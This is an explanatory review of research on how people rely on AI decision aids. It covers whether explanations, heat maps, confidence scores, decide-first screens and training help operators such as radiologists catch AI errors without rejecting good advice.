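In one hypothetical example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The usual measures would count this as a success, because the advice was right and the hiker relied on it. But the length of the path was only part of the problem, and the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

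Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between "small-world" problems, where people know the options and possible outcomes, and "large-world" problems, where people may not know all the options or even exactly what they want. They argue that calibrating trust requires a known right answer, a stable standard to judge the AI against and a fixed description of the problem. Large-world problems often lack all three. The AI may even change what the person wants, and with it the standard for judging its advice.

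They propose that AI systems also help at higher levels of decision-making. A person first has to decide what their goals and options are, then how to choose, and only then which option to take. Following a recommendation is one way to choose, and it may not be the best.

One reply is that researchers only need a better formula, such as one by Guo and colleagues that compares people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who knows how good or bad each outcome would be. This would correct a fault in the two reliance measures, which treat a missed bleed as no worse than a false flag. Benk and Sokol answer that the approach works only after someone has decided what the problem is and how much each outcome matters.

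Hullman and colleagues go further and argue that experiments without such a framework cannot rigorously show that people decided badly. Benk and Sokol agree that many experiments leave the decision problem underspecified, but they object that this standard would exclude the open-ended decisions where people most need help. They also concede a difficulty with their own proposal to judge a decision by how someone made it instead of how it turned out. Few people would call the hiker's choice a success after the injury, even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

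Benk and Sokol's argument leaves the reliance measures useful for many operators, and they do not claim that trust is irrelevant. Whether a scan shows a bleed is close to a small-world question, and the hospital can usually find out later which answer was right. The decision to give a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug is further from one, because it can also depend on how the patient would weigh a risk of death against a risk of lasting disability. A doctor could accept every correct output from the tool, reject every wrong one and still choose a treatment the patient would have refused.

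## Do explanations and other on-screen aids help operators judge AI advice?

In experiments, explanations have often made people follow advice more, and have less often made them better at telling good advice from bad. The reader who went through the 200 scans needed help with the second, having deferred to the tool almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. If an on-screen explanation showed that a flag rested mostly on the portable-scanner label, the reader could discount the flag, and if it pointed to a crescent of fresh blood, the reader could accept it. People have hoped for this kind of help since Gorry wanted doctors to be able to find the faulty step in a program's reasoning.

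In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Participants received advice, with or without explanations, from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

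Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians in 2023. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice they received came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which should have exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how AI advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

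| | Advice alone | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased advice caused an 11-point drop, which the heat maps reduced by only about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To use the heat maps, a clinician would have had to infer from a highlighted patch of bone that the model was responding to the patient's age.

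### When checking is cheaper than working it out

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed a reason for such results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps people judge advice only as far as it lets them verify that the advice is correct, and that explanations rarely do. For example, most people need several minutes to find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can quickly check that 89 × 97 is right. If a program gave that answer, learning that the final 3 had influenced it most would not save any work.

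Someone who receives advice can accept it unchecked, check it, or work out the answer themselves. Checking makes sense if it takes less effort than working out the answer and if a mistake matters enough. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that varied effort and reward, in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. On hard mazes, which are slow to solve from scratch, explanations reduced over-reliance, but on easy ones they did not. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to follow, and people followed wrong advice less when right answers earned them more money.

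On this account, an outline around a suspected bleed should help a radiologist, because looking at one spot is quicker than searching the whole scan. A Shapley value of 0.35 for the shadow should not help, because the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is blood. The outline would be little help to a trainee who cannot tell calcium from blood, since the effort of checking depends on the person as well as on the explanation.

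### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, used two tasks that differ in how easily a person can check a written explanation. One was a visual puzzle in which people choose the missing picture in a three-by-three grid of shapes. In a first study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer. The explanation did not improve accuracy further (48.8%), but it raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, which the answer alone had not done.

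The main experiments gave groups of 20 students ten puzzles or ten LSAT questions each. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Some groups saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw an explanation written by a language model, or the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer.

| Task and aid | Followed the AI when it was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
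|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, participants who saw fluent explanations corrected 13 of the 80 wrong answers the AI gave them, while those who saw only probabilities corrected 30 of 80. Fluent explanations may hide the AI's errors and bare probabilities may expose them, but an experiment of this size cannot establish that. The first version of the paper called the differences in error recovery highly significant, but the test figures it gave were the same as those for overall accuracy. A revision in August 2026, which dropped "Persuasion Paradox" from the title, reports that the difference across conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

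Even if the pattern is real, which display is better depends on how often the AI is right. Overall accuracy equals the AI's accuracy times the first column, plus its error rate times the second. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, overall accuracy is higher with probabilities (60.5%) than with explanations (57.0%). If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would be higher with explanations (77.4%) than with probabilities (72.0%). The two displays would be equal if the AI were right about 72% of the time. A hospital that looks only at average accuracy could therefore choose the display under which its staff catch fewer errors, even though catching errors is one of the main reasons for having them there.

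The LSAT results were quite different. Students who saw explanations were right 72.5% of the time, well above the AI's own 60%. They also corrected more of its errors, but the statistical test figures for that comparison are again identical to those for accuracy, so the accuracy result is firmer.

Fok and Weld's account fits this contrast. An LSAT question contains all the text a student needs to check a written argument. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the student has to turn sentences back into shapes, which may be as much work as solving the puzzle. But the account doesn't explain why explanations by LSAT experts, which students could also compare with the text, produced an accuracy of only 55.5%. It also doesn't explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations on the same kind of question. Cohen and colleagues point out that their two experiments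 also differed in the AI model, the explanations and the probabilities, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

### Marks on a medical image

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of the imaginary scan tool, reported in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. They asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Everyone read every scan three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's answer alone, and with its answer plus marks on the scan.

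The marks reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding, as the account predicts. A reader who doubts a bare flag has to search the scan again, while a reader who sees a mark can check one place and may find the thin bleed they had missed. The account also predicts that marks will help readers reject false flags on calcium, but the benefit Gaube and colleagues report came from readers accepting good advice they would otherwise have rejected. They found that rejecting good advice did more harm than following bad advice.

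*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the version in The Lancet Digital Health, reports that the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. Compared with no AI, correct marked advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. A reader who would be right on 80% of scans alone would then be right on about 88%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the marks.

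The marks did not save time. Yesil reports a difference of 1.81 seconds per scan between reading with correct, marked AI advice and reading without AI, which is small enough to be due to chance. Checking a mark may be quicker than searching the scan again, but a careful reader still looks at the rest of it.

Dermatologists have also benefited from explanations that resemble their own reasoning. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system whose explanations closely matched those of clinicians. It raised clinicians' trust and confidence significantly compared with a conventional AI system, but not their accuracy. A later experiment with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), did find higher accuracy with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). Less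 experienced dermatologists gained no more than experienced ones. Higher average accuracy could come from rejecting more bad advice or from accepting more good advice, and only the first would mean that explanations help operators catch the AI's errors.

### The same explanation for lay people and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured the effects of right and wrong AI advice separately. They asked 623 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some people also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

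| | Prediction and confidence only | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Average change | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations were the best aid on average but the worst when the AI made a mistake. When the AI was right, people trusted the explanations even if dermatologists had rated them poor.

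Checking the misleading explanations did not protect people, because the statements in an explanation can be easy to check without making the AI's answer any easier to check. In one case, the AI had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation said that one half did not match the other. Anyone could see in the photograph that the mole was lopsided, but a lay person could not know that some harmless moles are lopsided too.

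The researchers also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph in their own words. They describe the experienced doctors as resilient to the AI's errors. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the doctors did best when shown only the AI's prediction, and that written explanations helped them least. The lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. If so, the doctors could check the name of a disease from memory, and the explanation added reading without helping them.

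The doctors may have been resilient partly because the task was difficult. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few right answers that wrong advice could change. Wrong advice could reduce accuracy much more for a radiologist who is right on 80% of scans.

### Written reasoning for professionals

Step-by-step reasoning gives a specialist more to check than a bare answer does. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the short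 answer and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the AI was wrong, radiologists gave its answer 30.4% of the time if they saw the reasoning, 25.0% to 30.6% if they saw the short answer, and 63.3% to 80.0% if they saw the list. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly in other ways. Radiologists who saw it followed right answers slightly more often, and much more often where the AI's explanation was faulty. The AI was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the short answer). The reasoning format still did better after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but its advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where every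 format was equally right or wrong.

This is a problem for the verification account, since radiologists are well able to check a medical argument. Perhaps the step that mattered was often a reading of the image, which they could check only by reading the image themselves. The reasoning for a wrong diagnosis also contains true facts about the patient, just as the lopsided mole really was lopsided.

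Explanations do seem to help when they cite evidence that a person can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in tournaments. The players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped the players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. A player who has just heard a clue can judge at once whether it fits. But the players also trusted explanations because of features that did not indicate that the AI was right, such as quotations.

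A smoother display can make people check AI advice less. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 57 people with experience of AI reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection software was right on 14 and wrong on six. One group saw only the software's verdicts, another could explore explanations on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chatbot for the same information.

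| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a right answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both forms of explanation raised accuracy, and both made people more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%, so most of the gain could have come from agreeing more often. This is plausible because the explanations described how the software had weighed dozens of technical measurements, and people still had to go through those measurements to confirm an attack. The chatbot's summary made that step easier to skip. The size of the fall in the bottom row is uncertain because it rests on at most six alerts per person, and the reported significance tests for reliance look too strong for 57 people. The participants were not working drone operators.

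### Showing how likely the system is to be wrong

A screen can show the probability that the AI's advice is right instead of giving reasons, and an operator can read it in a second. This helps only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the outputs it gives a probability of 80% are right.

Calibration alone is not enough to help a reader judge individual scans. The scan tool was right on 183 of the 200 scans, so if it showed "91.5%" every time, it would be perfectly calibrated on those scans, but the reader would learn nothing about any particular one. If it instead showed 95% on standard scans and 60% on portable ones, it would be equally well calibrated, and a reader who is right 80% of the time would know to prefer their own judgement on the portable scans. Like the supplier's test results, these probabilities could become misleading if the hospital's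 patients changed.

An AI's stated confidence is often a poor guide where people most need it. On the LSAT questions, Cohen and colleagues found that the language model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which may be why probabilities did not help there. The probabilities shown with the visual puzzles were often spread across several answers. When the quiz teams and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers worked little better than tossing a coin. Nguyen and colleagues included wrong alerts with high confidence so that participants could not rely on the confidence score alone.

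Software can also act on the signal directly. Cohen and colleagues calculated the results of using the AI's answer to a puzzle whenever its two highest probabilities were far apart, and the student's answer otherwise. This combination would have been right 69.5% of the time, well above the students or the AI alone. They treat this as a benchmark because they calculated it from answers the students had already given. Under this rule, nobody would check the errors the AI is confident about.

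A trial reported in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings based on other models' ratings. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half the doctors saw only the advice. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a red, amber or green light. This score was based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

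That is among the better results for an on-screen aid, and it comes from doctors instead of students. But the true gain could be anywhere from trivial to large, and because the doctors saw both cues together, it is impossible to tell whether the benchmark figure or the light was responsible. The light may also have looked more useful than it would be in a hospital, because researchers inserted the errors by hand and other models were unlikely to repeat them. Those models may well share ChatGPT's natural mistakes if they learned from similar text, and the light would then be green beside a wrong answer.

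The usefulness of such a light depends on its accuracy, as the scan tool shows. Suppose the light turns red on 12 of the tool's 17 wrong outputs and on 18 of its 183 right ones. If a careful check takes two minutes and always catches an error, a reader who checks all 200 scans finds all 17 errors in 400 minutes. A reader who checks only the 30 red scans finds 12 errors in 60 minutes, but may be less likely to notice the other five than without the light, because they are marked green. If the light were no better than chance, the reader would find only two or three errors in those 60 minutes, and the other 14 or 15 would be marked green.

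### Making the operator decide first

Another approach changes when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which uses screen designs that require people to think before accepting an answer. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Depending on the version, they had to choose before seeing its suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. However, participants disliked the most effective designs the most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy hard thinking.

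Xu and colleagues compared showing people the AI's suggestion before and after they made their own diagnosis. Both lay people and doctors did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion first. The claim is more cautious in the abstract of the published version, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, where showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". In terms of the verification account, making their own diagnosis first helps because people work out an answer before they are tempted to skip that step, and then have something to compare the advice with.

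People who have already decided may refuse good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* tested the decide-first order on more than 300 medical professionals, who read images and heart traces in six kinds of diagnosis. AI advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points, and they rejected good advice more often than they followed bad advice. The quiz players also answered first. When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team passed over the right answer 64.5% of the time, and strong teams were especially prone to this. If a tool is much more accurate than its operators, a screen that protects them from its errors could therefore lower their overall accuracy.

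Deciding first also takes time, though how much depends on the job. Radiologists who must read every scan anyway lose little time by recording an answer before they see the tool's outline. If that adds 20 seconds to each case, 30 scans take ten minutes longer. But if a hospital bought the tool so that staff could skip the full reading, requiring one would remove the time savings. An air defence unit with a minute to decide could spend most of it on a required first answer. Hospitals could ask for a first reading only where errors are common or dangerous, such as before a doctor gives a clot-dissolving drug.

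### Evidence for and against the operator's own idea

Most explanations are meant to justify the system's single recommendation. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which makes no recommendation and instead gives evidence for and against whichever hypotheses the user wants to consider. For example, someone reading a CT scan might suspect that a bright spot is calcium. The tool would then show that the spot is small and has sharp edges, which fits calcium, but also that it lies where bleeds often occur.

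This should help with the lopsided mole, since the screen would also list the features that suggest a harmless mole. It could also improve discussion. In 5.5% of cases, the quiz players ended with a right answer that neither they nor the AI had given at first. And it may suit experts who resent being told what to think. *Can Less Be More*, by de Vries, Franke and Schrills, cites research in which clinicians saw systems that recommend and defend a diagnosis as competitors, and some stopped using them.

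There is little direct evidence. De Vries and colleagues built a recommending and an evaluative version of a tool for treating broken forearms in children, and tested both with 11 doctors and ten medical students. Medical experts had written all the output in advance, including errors in three of the 12 cases. The researchers found no significant differences between doctors and students in how they responded to the change of version, but with only 21 participants they could have missed a large difference.

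There are also reasons to doubt Miller's proposal. Without a recommendation, operators lose the benefit of a tool that is usually right. They also have to think of the right hypothesis themselves, and examining several takes longer than examining one. A system could suggest hypotheses, but the ranked lists that Spitzer and colleagues tested led radiologists to accept more wrong answers than any other format. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities. Miller's proposal lets the user choose what to examine, which may be an important difference. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 explanation systems, which found that explanations that adapted through interaction with the user helped people most in making sense of a system, though few of the systems offered them.

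Evaluative AI is also the only one of these aids that would let a reader ask the tool about a scan it had not flagged. Marks and explanations appear only for what the tool has found, so a bleed it misses has neither. With evaluative AI, a reader could ask for evidence of a thin bleed along the skull. But if the network cannot detect such bleeds, it will probably report that there is none, and only a reader who already knows about that weakness will look again.

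## Can operators be trained to trust AI tools neither too much nor too little?

A clinician who doesn't know that a scan-reading tool misses thin bleeds has no particular reason to look for one in a scan the tool hasn't flagged. Telling people about such weaknesses may not change what they do. In 2010 *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the paper, was also running experiments in Berlin with more encouraging results. They suggest that warnings achieve little, but that people who have seen a tool fail catch more of its later errors, at least when the errors are of the same kind.

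### Practising with a tool that fails

The Berlin researchers had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system while doing two smaller tasks. When something broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check its diagnosis by opening the relevant gauges, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey warned everyone that a diagnostic aid could fail, but showed only some of them wrong diagnoses during training. Those who saw the errors later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. However, they did not check the system more closely while the aid was silent, when it might have been missing a fault. The training also did not protect everyone from following a wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*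 (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants did so.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested training that included missed alarms. They recruited another 24 students and excluded one for not following the procedure. For half of the students, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected faults. The others saw ten correct alarms. Both groups heard the same warning to check the aid. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

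| Error | Students who only heard the warning | Students who had also seen missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that raised no alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that raised no alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone did little. The warned group then learned about as much from a single missed alarm during the work as the others had learned from the training. In a hospital, a missed alarm could kill a patient. The groups had only about ten people each, so the percentages are rough, but the first difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

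The bottom row shows that students who had learned to watch for missing alarms were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, a reader who practises on thin bleeds that the scan tool missed may search unflagged scans more carefully but still accept a false flag on a calcium deposit. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function an aid performs.

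Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, examined how long the effect lasts. They warned 88 students to check every diagnosis, then gave half of them a wrong one at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, everyone received a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had not seen a wrong diagnosis before, nine (20%) followed it, compared with two (5%) of the 44 who had.

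The early failure also reduced students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept checking even after it recovered, and opened 97% of the necessary gauges on average, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. A hospital should want roughly the same behavior from someone who reads scans, which is to trust the tool and still look at the scan. However, the session lasted about two hours, so the study didn't test how people behave after six months.

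Checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every gauge needed to detect the error, but four of them could not correctly recall the readings. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A reader could likewise scroll to the right image out of habit without taking it in, and software that recorded the clicks would count the scan as properly checked.

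These results are compatible with the 2010 conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated entirely, because experience of failures only made errors less common. But the experiments mostly measured mistakes that come from trusting the aid too much, so they show little about whether trainees also rejected good advice.

### What remains after a 20-hour course

Doctors with much longer training in AI still follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), since published in NEJM AI, describes a trial that recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers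 had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the advice.

Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases must have fallen by about 28 points on average.

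All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial shows that bias remains after training but not whether training reduced it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or far more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 doctors, also enrolled only those with AI training.

The 14 points probably overstate how far the errors misled the doctors, because doctors who received wrong advice also went without right advice. Suppose a doctor would score 75% on a case alone and 85% with good advice. If the doctor recognises bad advice and ignores it, the score is 75%, ten points lower than with good advice, even though the bad advice misled no one. Qazi and colleagues had no group without advice, so they could not separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice.

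*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Teng and colleagues in which 111 medical students answered 25 exam questions with no AI, with correct AI explanations or with misleading ones. Compared with having no AI, correct explanations did not improve accuracy and misleading ones reduced it. Students who saw misleading explanations also tended to be confident whether their answers were right or wrong.

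Shorter teaching has similar limits. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed. The students could therefore tell that the chatbot had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had helped.

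The chatbot helped more students than it harmed, and the weakest students gained most. But students who cannot tell good influence from bad will not learn the difference by using the chatbot more. Hayden and colleagues suggest that a teacher lead a discussion after such exercises. An employer could probably meet the EU's weakened AI literacy duty with the lecture alone.

### Teaching where one particular tool fails

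General courses on AI will not tell a reader about calcium deposits. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, propose teaching people about one system through a small number of well-chosen cases. For each past case *i*, their method compares the expected cost of the person's mistakes with that of the AI's:

- If the person's expected cost on case *i* is at least as high as the AI's, the lesson is to rely on the AI.
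- Otherwise, the lesson is to rely on one's own judgement.

They assume that people judge a new case by remembering similar ones. A trainee gives each remembered case weight in proportion to its similarity, and falls back on prior habit if they have seen no similar cases. An algorithm then builds the set of teaching cases one at a time. At each step, it chooses the case, and the range of similar cases it should represent, to reduce the combined errors of the person and the AI as much as possible. For a scan reader, it might choose a calcium deposit that the tool wrongly flags and a faint bleed that the tool catches but this reader tends to miss.

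The trainee answers each case and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see two contrasting cases that show where the lesson stops applying, and write a rule in their own words, such as "this AI is bad at questions about flowers".

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online, who answered questions about written passages. Trained participants could hand a question to the AI but could not see its answer first, so they had to remember what it was good at. The World Economic Forum's *Can you trust your AI assistant?* reports that about half of them wrote accurate rules. Those who did got 63% of the questions right, while those whose rules were inaccurate got 54%. Untrained participants who could see the AI's answers got 57%.

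If half of the trainees scored 63% and half 54%, their average was 58.5%, barely above the untrained group. The nine-point difference between the two halves may also exaggerate the value of a good rule, because people who wrote accurate rules may already have been more careful readers. Still, the training let people do about as well without seeing the AI's answers as others who could see them.

Mozannar adds that even trainees with accurate rules did not always follow them. For example, a scan reader could write that flags on portable scans are often false and still accept the next flag on a portable scan. Training therefore has to give people practice in applying a rule as well as stating it.

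A hospital could give trainees a list of rules for when to trust an AI instead of having them work out the rules themselves. In 2023 Mozannar and a larger team used software to generate such rules. The software searched for groups of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in plain words. Training people on these descriptions improved their accuracy by about 5% when they looked for traffic lights in blurred images. It made little difference on multiple-choice questions, possibly because the AI's explanations already helped people judge when to trust its answers.

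All of this depends on having a right answer to teach from. Social workers who screen reports of child maltreatment often have none, because a model may predict one outcome while the worker has to consider much else about the family. *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) proposes teaching "critical use" instead, which means weighing a prediction against information the model lacks. In a randomised online experiment, novices practised screening cases with an AI's predictions, with no real child at risk. Their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers, and they explained their decisions by referring to written case histories that the model was not given.

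Novices who learn to decide like experienced workers can still be wrong. If those workers share a prejudice against certain families, novices could learn that too. The approach still suits decisions that depend partly on a patient's wishes, such as whether to give a clot-dissolving drug.

### Whether knowing more about AI helps

A little general knowledge of AI might even make people rely on it too readily. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

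People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

If background in AI caused this pattern, a short introductory course could take staff from caution to overconfidence. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with different backgrounds may have differed in other ways. Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so the lower figure for the most knowledgeable people could mean they rejected more bad advice, more good advice or both.

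In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where all students learn about military technology and working with AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%.

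The cadets also took into account how well the source of the advice had been tested, which is what an employer would want from training. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the AI or analyst was described as extensively tested and trained, and 4.6% of the time when that work was described as unfinished. For the public, the two rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%).

But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but cadets may have differed from the public in other ways that the researchers didn't measure, so training is one of several possible causes.

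Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. These figures probably don't measure under-reliance, because a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer seems to count as having rejected correct advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

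### Learning to accept good advice

Training that shows only the AI's failures could make scan readers reject too much of its advice. In the Berlin simulation, one wrong diagnosis sharply reduced trust. Rejecting too much could be harmful, since Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting good advice did more harm than following bad advice when people looked for bleeding on head CT scans.

One remedy is to show trainees their own mistakes. The hospital could have each reader go through old scans without the tool, then compare their answers with the confirmed diagnoses and the tool's output. Some weeks later, the reader would assess similar scans with the tool switched on, and learn the diagnosis after deciding on each one. Some of these scans would be of a type that the tool had got right and the reader had got wrong, and others of a type where the reader had done better.

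The mix of practice cases affects how much readers learn to trust the tool. On the 200 scans discussed earlier, the reader and the tool disagreed 43 times, and the tool was right in 33 of those cases (77%). If readers practiced on equal numbers of disagreements where the tool was right and where it was wrong, they would learn to expect it to be right only half the time they disagree. The hospital should therefore tell readers the true proportion and finish the training with an ordinary run of scans.

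Operators also need to learn the correct answers promptly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for a right or a wrong answer. When they saw the correct answer after each of five conversations, they learned to follow a consistently right model 67% of the time, compared with 21% for a consistently wrong one. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38% of the time.

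People relied heavily on the models from the start and became warier only when they saw evidence of errors, so trust in the accurate model did not build up gradually. The researchers chose questions that people found difficult, so a radiologist reading scans could probably detect more bad advice unaided. But the result is a reason not to assume that staff will learn a tool's strengths simply by using it. A radiologist on the night shift who never hears the final diagnosis is in much the same position as the participants without feedback.

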